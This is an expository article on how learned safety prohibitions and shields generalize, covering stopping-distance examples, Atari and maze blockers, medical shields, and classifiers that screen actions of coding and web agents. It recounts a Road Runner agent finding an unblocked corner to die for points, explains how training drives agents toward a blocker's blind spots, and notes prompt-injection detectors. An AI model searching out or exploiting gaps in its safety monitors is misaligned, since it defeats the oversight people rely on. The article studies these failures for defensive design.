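# How learned prohibitions generalize to nearby situations

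## Safe states, unsafe states and the two ways to misplace a boundary

A learned prohibition is a rule, estimated from examples, that puts some situations or actions off limits for an automated system. The system will always meet far more situations than the examples include, so the rule has to cover cases that nobody labelled. The system gives up harmless and useful options if the rule prohibits too much, and causes the harm its trainers wanted to prevent if the rule prohibits too little. Engineers have built such rules for game-playing programs, robots and language models, and each group has had to make different assumptions about what makes situations similar.

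Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, improves by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, a complete description of its situation. For a delivery drone, the state consists of its position, speed and battery charge, and the wind. The agent picks an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Nothing in this loop prevents accidents, because the agent has to try actions to discover what they do. Könighofer and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after an agent has finished exploring, and was penalized for every accident during training, it is not guaranteed to be safe.

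### Two sets and two errors

The *unsafe set*, U, contains the states, or state-action pairs, that are harmful in themselves or lead to harm whatever the agent does next. U is a fact about the world, and designers almost never know all of it. The set that the learned rule forbids is Û ("U-hat"). A *false prohibition* is a safe state or pair that the rule forbids (in Û ∖ U), and a *missed danger* is an unsafe one that it permits (in U ∖ Û).

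Control engineers have other names for the same two errors. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls them "false unsafe" and "false safe", and treats a false safe as worse because it can end in a collision, while a false unsafe only reduces performance. That seems right for a car on a race track, but it is less clear when the forbidden action was the way to help somebody.

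The size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. A missed danger hurts only an agent that goes there, so the harm is the sum over U ∖ Û of ρ(s, a) × harm(s, a), where ρ(s, a) is the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call this fraction the occupancy of the policy. The loss from a false prohibition is how often the agent would have entered the forbidden state without the rule, times what it would have gained there. Logs of the agent's behaviour do not contain this number, because the agent never enters a state that the rule successfully closes off.

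A benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows that a large error in a learned boundary can do little damage. They simulated a car on a track simple enough that they could compute the true safe set numerically and compare learned boundaries with it. One learned filter had a false-unsafe rate of 36.83% and no false safes. It completed its trials without a collision and passed 90.46 gates on average, more than any other method. A filter with a nearly exact boundary, wrong on 0.21% of the safe side, passed 88.00. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first network was accurate in the states that mattered for driving the course and inaccurate elsewhere.

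How often an agent visits a given state also changes during training. A beginner that acts at random may enter a missed danger once in ten thousand steps. If it then learns that the shortest route to its reward runs right beside that spot, it may enter the danger once in a hundred steps. Accidents would then be a hundred times more frequent, even though the rule had not changed. A safety test of an earlier policy is therefore weak evidence about the current one. An accident can reveal a missed danger, but a false prohibition is harder to discover because it keeps the agent away from the only place where it could learn that the rule was wrong.

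### A corridor with a pit

In a small example, a corridor runs from position 0 to position 10, and the floor is missing from 7 onward. The agent does not know this. Its five labels mark positions 1, 3 and 5 as safe and 8 and 9 as unsafe. For now, it moves slowly enough to stop instantly, so U is the stretch from 7 to 10, which has length 3.

Exact memory forbids only the two positions labeled unsafe, so it never forbids anything safe but misses almost the whole pit. A radius of 0.5 around each unsafe point forbids 7.5 to 9.5, which misses two equally long stretches of the pit, 7 to 7.5 and 9.5 to 10. Only the first matters to an agent coming from the left, because it would have to cross the pit to reach the second. A radius of 2 forbids everything from 6 on, including one unit of safe floor.

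The nearest-label rule gives each position the label of the closest example. The last safe label is at 5 and the first unsafe one is at 8, so the rule forbids everything beyond the midpoint, 6.5, which is half a unit too much. A more cautious designer might permit only positions within 1 of a safe example, which here means 0 to 6. This matches the result of the rule with a radius of 2, but only by coincidence. If the corridor ran on to 20 with no labels past 10, the radius rule would permit position 15 and the cautious rule would forbid it.

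Now suppose the agent moves fast enough to need a distance of 1.5 to stop. If it is at 5.5 or beyond, it goes over the edge even if it brakes at once, so the unsafe set starts at 5.5 and has a length of 4.5. All five labels are still correct, because an agent that brakes at 5 comes to rest at 6.5, on solid floor. The rules in the table therefore stay the same, and every one of them is now too tight.

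| Rule | Forbids | Agent that stops dead (danger from 7) | Agent that needs 1.5 to stop (danger from 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact memory | 8 and 9 only | misses nearly all 3 units | misses nearly all 4.5 units |
| Radius 0.5 around unsafe points | 7.5 to 9.5 | misses 1 unit | misses 2.5 units |
| Radius 2 around unsafe points | 6 to 10 | forbids 1 safe unit | misses 0.5 unit |
| Nearest label | 6.5 to 10 | forbids 0.5 safe unit | misses 1 unit |
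| Only within 1 of a safe point | 6 to 10 | forbids 1 safe unit | misses 0.5 unit |

Position alone does not fully describe the state, because stopping distance depends on speed. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle calculates that an object moving at speed v, with a braking force of at most 1 per unit of mass, needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. A stopping distance of 1.5 therefore means a speed of about 1.73, and the true boundary of the unsafe region lies at 7 − v²/2. At speed 1 that is exactly 6.5, so the nearest-label boundary is correct only for an agent at that speed. It forbids some safe positions to slower agents and allows some unsafe positions to faster ones.

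A rule that receives only the position cannot fix this by moving its boundary. From position 6, an agent with speed 1 stops at 6.5 and an agent with speed 1.73 cannot stop before 7.5, but the rule has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses this observation to derive a lower bound on how many safe cases a filter must refuse. The paper groups recorded cases into cells, where a filter treats all cases in a cell alike, and measures the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Any filter that makes one decision per cell and lets no recorded unsafe case through must refuse at least that share of the safe cases.

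### Harm at the last step and harm already on its way

The two versions of the corridor also differ in when the agent can still avoid falling. An agent standing at 6.9 has one bad action, a step forward, and any check that blocks that step prevents the fall. An agent at position 6 with a speed of 1.73 has no good action left, because even full braking brings it to the edge at a speed of 1. If it makes ten decisions per unit of time, it will make several more before it falls, but none of them will change the outcome. It could last have avoided the fall at 5.5, when it was still 1.5 units from the edge.

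Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an everyday example: a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything. They place it inside the "constraint set", the states where no rule has been broken, but outside the "safe set", the states from which the system can keep the rules indefinitely. States like the car's are also commonly called *irrecoverable*. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines a state as k-irrecoverable if failure is certain within k steps under any control. The fast agent at position 6 is 8-irrecoverable. The word "safe" is used inconsistently enough to mislead. Eisele and colleagues would call the car "safe" but "unviable", while others reserve "safe" for states from which failure can still be avoided. The car is in the unsafe set under the definition of U above.

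With a complete model of the environment, a computer can find these states by working backward. Könighofer and colleagues describe the procedure for a grid world in which wind or an opponent may interfere. It starts with the states where the harm occurs. It then adds every state from which the environment can push the agent into a state already in the set, whatever action the agent takes, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. A planner can also search forward, if it looks far enough ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes for this purpose that once a violation is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps. For the fast agent in the corridor, that number is about seventeen, so a planner that looks five steps ahead would not detect the danger at 5.6.

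A learned rule has no model of how the agent moves, and its training data usually doesn't label the states from which harm is unavoidable. Accident records mark where the harm happened. If the accidents were falls into a pit, a rule that generalizes tightly from those records will apply only at the pit's edge. That is soon enough for an agent that can stop instantly, but far too late for one that needs room to stop. Learning the earlier boundary requires examples from before the accident, or a way to attribute the harm to the states that led to it.

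An incident that Hobbs and colleagues recount shows that a check has to act well before the harm it is meant to prevent. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Why labels alone leave the boundary open

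For the agent that stops instantly, a radius of 1 around the unsafe labels is correct because it forbids exactly 7 to 10. For the fast agent, the correct radius is 2.5. Every radius below 3 is consistent with all five labels, so the labels give no reason to choose one of these values over another.

The corridor has eleven whole-number positions. Five have labels and six do not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the rest, all consistent with the data. Averaged over these 64, any rule gets three of the six unlabelled positions right, no better than flipping a coin. This is a small instance of a "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert proved in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) states the general result that, over all possible two-way labellings, every learner averages 50% on examples it has not seen.

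Learning is still possible, because real problems have more structure than the average assumes. The average treats a corridor in which safe and deadly floor alternate at random as no less likely than a corridor with one pit. If we assume a single pit that runs to the end, 61 of the 64 completions drop out, and the pit must begin at 6, 7 or 8. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) conclude in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that any procedure that goes from data to conclusions must contain an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some completions over others. More labels reduce the uncertainty but don't remove the need for such a bias. In the continuous corridor, a new safe label at 6.5 cuts the undecided stretch from 3 units to 1.5, and the next label cuts it again, but some stretch always remains. The labels that would help most are also the most dangerous to collect, because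 they lie closest to the edge.

Smoothness is one such assumption. Suppose the agent's instrument measures its clearance from the pit and reads 2 at position 5. If the reading can fall by at most 1 per unit of corridor, the floor is safe up to 7. If the engineer can guarantee only that it falls by at most 2 per unit, the floor is known to be safe only up to 6. A "safe" label without a margin would not show that any other position is safe. Wang and colleagues describe a verification method that uses this kind of limit, called a Lipschitz bound, to extend a check at one sampled state to a ball of states around it.

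Other rules, including the radius and nearest-label rules, rely on a distance measure. In a corridor, the choice of measure seems to matter little. Once the state includes speed, someone has to decide how many units of position one unit of speed is worth, and that decision moves the boundary just as a new label would.

The rule also needs a default for *unfamiliar* (*out-of-distribution*) states, which are unlike those in the training data. Position 15 in the longer corridor is unfamiliar and may or may not be dangerous, but the rule has to treat it as either safe or unsafe. A cautious default with a fixed margin can go from too strict to too permissive as data arrive, even if every label is correct. For example, an agent that may go anywhere within 1 of a known safe point walks to 6, finds it safe, and may now go up to 7, which is the correct limit. It then labels 6.5 as safe, and the same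 rule lets it go up to 7.5, half a unit into the pit.

Unfamiliarity goes with *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world itself. The agent's uncertainty about position 6 is epistemic, because one visit would settle it. If a draught pushes the agent forward on one step in twenty, its uncertainty about whether the next step from 6.9 ends in a fall is aleatoric, and a thousand visits would only improve its estimate of how often the draught pushes it.

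Whether an outcome counts as chance depends on which variables the model includes. An observer who records positions but not speeds will see that agents at position 6 sometimes fall and sometimes don't, and may attribute this to chance. If the observer also records speeds, the falls become predictable. *JUCAL* (2026) mentions measuring additional features as a remedy, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is random only to someone who doesn't know the coin's exact physical state.

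Eisele and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Their filter keeps the agent out of regions where the disagreement is large, and these regions shrink as the agent collects data. However, there is no agreed measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found researchers using density, information and variance measures under that name, so two filters that forbid "uncertain" states may well forbid different ones.

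### Shields and their thresholds

A *shield*, or safety filter, is a component that checks the action a policy proposes and replaces it with a safer one if the check fails, without changing the policy itself. Some shields act before the agent chooses, giving it a list of permitted actions. In the strict sense that Könighofer and colleagues use, designers compute a shield from a formal model of the environment, and it comes with a proof. Many later systems keep this arrangement but replace the formal model with a learned estimate.

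The check usually compares a number with a *threshold*. For Könighofer and colleagues, the number is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can after the action in question. If this probability is above the threshold ε, the shield blocks the action, so a higher ε makes the shield less restrictive.

The effect appears in a simulation where a drone delivers a package between buildings and the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. With ε = 0 and a 20-step lookahead, the drone learned to fly around a building and ended with a lower reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew through the gap between the buildings and kept slightly farther from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with the shield that allowed no risk.

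The threshold applies to each decision separately and does not cap the total risk. Suppose an action causes an accident one time in ten, and ε is 0.1. The shield permits the action because the agent could take no further risks afterwards, and it permits the action again at the next step for the same reason. An agent that takes the action four times in a row has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracked the risks already taken would avoid this, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count past risks even when no accident followed.

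A shield can also be too restrictive to work. Carr, Jansen and colleagues observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield whose only task is to avoid bad states may block every action and leave the agent stuck.

Moving a learned shield's threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Changing the radius has the same effect in the corridor, where widening it from 0.5 to 2 removes one unit of missed danger and adds one unit of false prohibition. Designers can choose the rate of one error in advance. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold using unsafe examples held back from training, so that a new unsafe action is allowed only with a small, chosen probability. This works even for a poor classifier, although it will refuse more safe actions. The guarantee holds only while new dangers resemble the held-back examples, so it would not cover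 a fast agent tested on labels from a slow one.

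## Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Atari games and unseen mazes

A learning agent creates this kind of mismatch itself, because its behaviour moves away from the examples people labelled at the start. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran into this problem when they tried to train game-playing agents without a single accident. A person watched the agent and stopped harmful actions before they reached the game. Nobody can watch for the tens of millions of frames that such training takes, so the researchers also trained a *blocker* to take over, a classifier that checks each proposed action and stops those it predicts to be dangerous.

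### Four and a half hours of human blocking

Nothing in an Atari game is really harmful, so the researchers chose one outcome in each of three games to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avert each catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

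At first an untrained agent played a slowed-down game while one of the researchers, acting as overseer, watched every frame. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The program stored each state and proposed action with the overseer's decision. After 4.5 hours the researchers paused the game and trained an image-recognition network, the blocker, to reproduce those decisions. The blocker took in the screen image and the proposed action, returned a score between 0 and 1, and stopped any action that scored above a threshold.

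Saunders and colleagues wanted the classifier to miss almost no dangerous actions, and accepted that it would also block safe ones. They started with a very low threshold, which blocked many actions, and raised it only until the agent could learn the game. The human then withdrew, and the classifier took over the blocking while the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker also needed a replacement for each action it blocked. In Pong it always substituted "up", and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the blocker never blocked the action with the lowest danger score. That exception ensured that the agent always had a permitted action, but it let a dangerous action through whenever every option was dangerous.

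In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on agents other than the one that had supplied its examples. The researchers tested it on agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents mastered the game. Pong was an easy case because the forbidden zone depends on little more than the paddle's vertical position.

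In Space Invaders, the labels depended heavily on the agent's habits. The agent starts each game at the left of the screen. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have needed 70 hours to collect examples from all three barriers. They solved the problem by starting some games in the centre and some on the right.

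The researchers also tested a penalty without blocking. The penalized agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate throughout training. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot to avoid the catastrophe zone. Once an agent stayed out of the zone, it was no longer penalized, and further training overwrote what it had learned. A blocker that stays in place doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Even after a penalized agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices.

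### How an agent found a way past the blocker

In Road Runner, the player is a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. The bird loses a life if it touches the coyote, though on the first level it is easy to escape. However, reinforcement learning agents were known to exploit the scoring by dying at the right moment, which makes the bird repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The researchers had therefore declared an outcome a catastrophe that could also increase the agent's reward.

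The first version of the blocker kept deaths rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still prevented the usual form of the trick, but the agent had found another form, running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote.

Saunders and colleagues presume that the corner fooled the network because it looks different from other positions. They then went through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained the network again. The average death rates were:

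| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | One death in every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The researchers improved the blocker by using better labels, without adding new examples from the corner. The overseers' original labels therefore probably caused some of the gap in the boundary, and the corner's unusual look may explain less of it than the researchers supposed. Even the improved blocker let through one death in every 10,000 frames, a high rate for a system meant to allow none.

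The agent did not need to know that a blocker existed to get past it. Suppose a blocker catches 999 of every 1,000 kinds of fatal move. An agent that tries fatal moves at random will get one in 1,000 past it. If dying earns points, though, training changes which fatal moves the agent tries. The 999 kinds that the blocker stops bring a penalty, so they become rarer. The remaining kind brings points, so the agent repeats it more and more often. Eventually nearly all of the agent's fatal moves are of the one kind that the blocker misses, and the blocker's miss rate has gone from 0.1% to almost 100% although its network hasn't changed. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching randomly for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

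This makes the Pong agent that had learned to enter the forbidden zone a milder test than it sounds. An earlier, modified version of the game had rewarded it for entering the zone. Ordinary Pong gives no such reward, so the agent started with the habit but had no continuing incentive to find actions the classifier failed to block.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time needed to train a blocker:

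C = t × k × N

Here t is the average time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the network needs, and k is the number of observations the person must judge for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, k was 166 and N was 120. At those values, the person needs to judge about 20,000 observations, which takes 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The total was small because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and k rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had begun with an agent that already behaved that well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock. Examples of mistakes therefore take longer to collect from an agent that already behaves well.

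Dangers that are hard to reach also raise k. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that human oversight would take a year or more. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years. They suggested that agents could seek out dangers early on, or call the human only when they approach something new. But an agent that chooses when to call the human can miss a danger, just as the classifier can.

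Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to make each human label more useful. Their agent first learned a model of its surroundings and used it to plan, which they expected would give the human more varied examples to judge. On a small island where stepping into the water was the catastrophe, they trained a blocker on 1,000 human-checked steps from this agent. It caught every dangerous action in a test set, and 81% of the actions it blocked were dangerous. A blocker trained on 1,000 steps from an ordinary agent caught 96% of dangerous actions, and 70% of its blocks were correct. With only 500 steps from the ordinary agent, the blocker still caught 98%, but nearly half of the actions it blocked were safe.

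The blockers performed less well during training than their test scores suggested. The planning agent entered the water 22 times, even though its blocker had caught every danger in the test. The ordinary agent's blocker had caught 96% of dangers in the test, but it only reduced the number of times the agent entered the water from 188 to 157. The most likely explanation is that the agents later encountered situations that the test set did not represent.

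### Mazes the blocker had never seen

Each Atari blocker was used in the same game that its human-labelled examples came from. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when the same danger appears in a new layout. Each maze was a 5×5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava, and an attempt ended after fifty steps if it had done neither. In the harder version, the agent saw only the 3×3 cells around it and uncovered the rest of the map as it moved.

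The agent could touch lava any number of times in simulation. The program recorded every state and action, and whether the agent touched the lava, so no human had to label anything. The agent then got one attempt at each of a set of new mazes, with no further learning. The plain agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It still walked into lava in new mazes, even after training on 1,000 others.

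Kenton and colleagues trained the blocker on the recorded steps and used it to check each action before the agent took it. If the blocker rejected the agent's top-ranked action, it checked the second, then the third, and the attempt ended if it rejected them all. This reduced the number of catastrophes in unseen mazes. With more than 100 training mazes, however, the agent solved fewer mazes with the blocker than without it. The researchers think the blocker may have stopped too many safe moves.

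A single false prohibition can do a lot of harm in such a small maze. If the blocker wrongly rejects the only step that leads to the goal, it will reject that step every time the agent returns to the same view. Because the agent always takes its highest-rated permitted action, it may then shuttle between two cells until its fifty steps run out. It makes sense that this harm showed up only with more training mazes, because an agent that would have failed anyway is no worse off when a blocker closes off the right path. As the plain agent improves, there are more successful runs for the blocker to spoil. Kenton and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider running out of time an acceptable failure and lava an unacceptable one.

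They also tried an *ensemble*, a group of nine networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. The agent acted on the average of their estimates. In one unseen maze, one of the nine rated the step into the lava highest, but the agent did not take it because another action had a higher average. Most of the modified agents touched lava less often than the plain one, although each balanced avoiding lava and reaching the goal differently.

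### A jump that cannot be taken back

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the player runs to the right, jumps over obstacles and collects a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except the lava. They trained five agents separately on the same 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Combining the five agents by majority vote or by averaging reduced catastrophes slightly with 10 training levels, but not significantly with more. Another method, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did worse than a single ordinary agent.

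Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the mazes, the agent burned one step after its mistake. In CoinRun, it jumps and spends several steps in the air, unable to change course, before landing in the lava. It is in an irrecoverable state from take-off, like the fast agent in the corridor that could no longer stop before the pit.

A blocker trained as in the mazes would learn to block the wrong actions in such a jump. Suppose the agent takes off at step 1 and hits the lava at step 4. The records mark the jump at step 1 as safe, since no lava followed immediately, and mark whatever the agent did at step 3 as catastrophic. The blocker would therefore allow the fatal jump and then block every action in mid-air, when no action could keep the agent out of the lava. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only catastrophes that a player can avert at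 the last moment.

### Disagreement as a warning

The five agents were more useful as an alarm. Each had a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into a warning score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the average of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ, and α and β are adjustable weights. The agent would call for help when U crossed a threshold. With α = −1 and β = 1, for example, U rises when the estimates of reward are low or widely spread. If the five estimates are 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3, then μ is 3.1, σ is 0.14 and U is −2.96. If they are 4.5, 4.3, 3.9, 2.0 and 0.8, the average is still 3.1, but σ is 1.45 and U rises to −1.65.

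As in the filter of Eisele and colleagues, the disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty: the shared training levels force the five estimates together on familiar ground, but not in an unfamiliar state. (Some robot filters, which come later, look for similar uncertainty in a model's predictions of the future.)

On 1,000 new levels, adding σ improved the prediction of catastrophes most clearly when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the catastrophe was one step away. It helped less with 25 training levels, and less when predicting catastrophes ten steps ahead. This limits its use for requesting human help, because one step before the lava the agent is usually in mid-air, and a human who takes over then can't save it.

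Later work gives little reason to expect that an agent can reliably use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for handing control to an expert and taking it back, in 19 changed environments that included harder levels of CoinRun. Some methods handed over control when the agent's preference for its chosen action was weak, and others when the situation looked unlike the training data. No method performed best in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen rate, often worked as well as the more elaborate methods.

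The score in that comparison was reward minus a penalty for using help, so a method could score well without preventing the worst accidents. Danesh and colleagues also trained handover rules with full access to the expert and the test environments, to find out what was achievable. In 15 of the 19 environments, these rules did better when they received the raw observation than when they received only the agent's internal signals. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to act alone learns little usable information about its own uncertainty.

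### Forecasts and changed conditions

A blocker that looks further ahead can act while danger is still avoidable. *SAFTER* (2026) tests whether a robot could still carry out a backup manoeuvre over the next stretch of time, whereas simpler filters check only its present state. In its experiments, this approach supported robust navigation in simulation and on a real robot when obstacles were arranged differently from those on the training maps.

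In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used forecasts to guard a simulated diabetes treatment, where insulin can cause harm long after the patient takes it. They trained agents with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, using one simulated patient for each age group and type of diabetes, and tested them on nine others. One algorithm did badly on all patients. The other seven kept the training patient's blood sugar in the healthy range more than 80% of the time, but this figure fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on unseen patients.

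Their shield predicts the patient's blood sugar for each action that the agent favours and makes an action less likely if the prediction falls outside a safe band. It uses the patient's recent record to adjust its predictions to that patient. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised the time in the healthy range by about 14 points for two of the stronger algorithms. A shield with fixed rules often made things worse than no shield. It responded to high blood sugar with a large dose of insulin, which made blood sugar fall too low, and then recommended a meal, which drove it up again.

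The predictive shield's safety margin depends on the accuracy of its forecast. Blood sugar counts as too low below 70 mg/dL, but the shield rejects any action with a forecast below 80. If the forecast has a 95% chance of being no more than 10 too high, a permitted action has at least a 95% chance of keeping the patient at 70 or above. It is an open question whether the forecast is that accurate for a new patient, and an unannounced meal could make it less accurate. Kwon and colleagues found that small errors made the shield overreact near the boundary, so they switched the predictive check off when the current reading was between 60 and 80 and relied on the agent instead. Below 60, the shield blocks all insulin and gives carbohydrates.

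*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) applies a similar approach to robots whose mass, friction or gravity has changed. The shield estimates the change while the robot is running and becomes more cautious when its predictions are unreliable. The paper warns of "false confidence" if the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

### Why a prohibition spreads to places where it is wrong

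Kenton and colleagues could only guess that false prohibitions explained their unsolved mazes. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues identified one way prohibitions spread too far, this time inside the agent's own policy, in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). In the dungeon game Craftax, an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. The action is useless everywhere else, so training makes it less likely. The same network parameters determine the agent's choices in every state, so the action also becomes less likely on staircases before the agent has ever reached one.

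They proved, for a simplified network, that the probability of such an action in an unvisited state is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push built up during training. The more similarly the network represents the new state and the visited ones, the more of this push carries over. Craftax has 43 actions, so each begins with a probability of about 2.3%. When K reaches 5, the upper limit is 0.016%. In the experiment, the probability of descending on a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and took more than 100 million frames to get back above 1%.

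A blocker can prevent this by removing impossible actions before the agent chooses, so that the agent never receives the discouraging signal. But an agent trained behind a perfect blocker also learns nothing about when an action is possible. When Zabounidis and colleagues took the blocker away, the agent's score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. They then trained a classifier alongside the agent to predict which actions were possible, and used it in place of the perfect blocker. With this learned blocker, the agent scored 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without any blocker.

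Training the classifier with each mistake weighted by how much it would change the agent's behaviour gave a score of 43.2, compared with 21.2 for a standard method without that weighting. The weighting helped because errors on a few rare but essential actions did far more harm than errors on common ones. Most of the forbidden actions in these games were merely useless, so the experiment is better evidence about lost opportunities than about accidents.

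### Blockers for agents that use computers

Since 2025, developers have put similar classifiers in front of language-model agents that operate websites and run commands. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators rated 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. The researchers used part of this collection to train a model that takes a screenshot and a proposed click as input. Their best model caught 90.2% of high-risk actions on new websites of a familiar kind, but only 66.8% on social and entertainment sites, which they had kept out of training.

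The same model was too strict elsewhere. It marked a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it did not yet place an order, and it flagged intermediate steps in a passport application where only the final submission had consequences. This is the reverse of the CoinRun problem, where labels taken from the last step would have put the boundary too late. The model put the boundary too early because the steps before the dangerous action resembled it.

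Learned prohibitions can also produce more false alarms when the setting changes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors that scan text for hidden instructions planted to hijack an agent. One of them, ProtectAI v2, raised a false alarm on 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another.

Unlike changing the threshold, giving a model better information about what a rule covers can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models on judging coding agents' actions against a set of rules, with and without examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. The examples included cases that look forbidden but aren't, which the "Checkout" case lacked. With the examples, every model caught more violations, and 21 of the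 23 also raised fewer false alarms. One model caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. The actions were synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, so the method may be less effective than these figures suggest.

Anthropic uses a blocker of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of asking the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that a fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check reviewed everything the first had flagged, the two together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger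 but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on how well the human would have done. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They did not know what the study was measuring, and an overseer whose only job is to watch for danger should do better. But a blocker that learns from human decisions also learns from the human's mistakes. In Road Runner, 20 minutes spent correcting those mistakes cut deaths by a factor of twenty.

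Anthropic's Claude Code also limits how long an agent can search for a way around the blocker. It stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, could search for 16 million frames, and each success made it more likely to repeat what had worked. Claude Code's classifier also does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decisions.

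## A learned penalty with an adjustable radius around accidents

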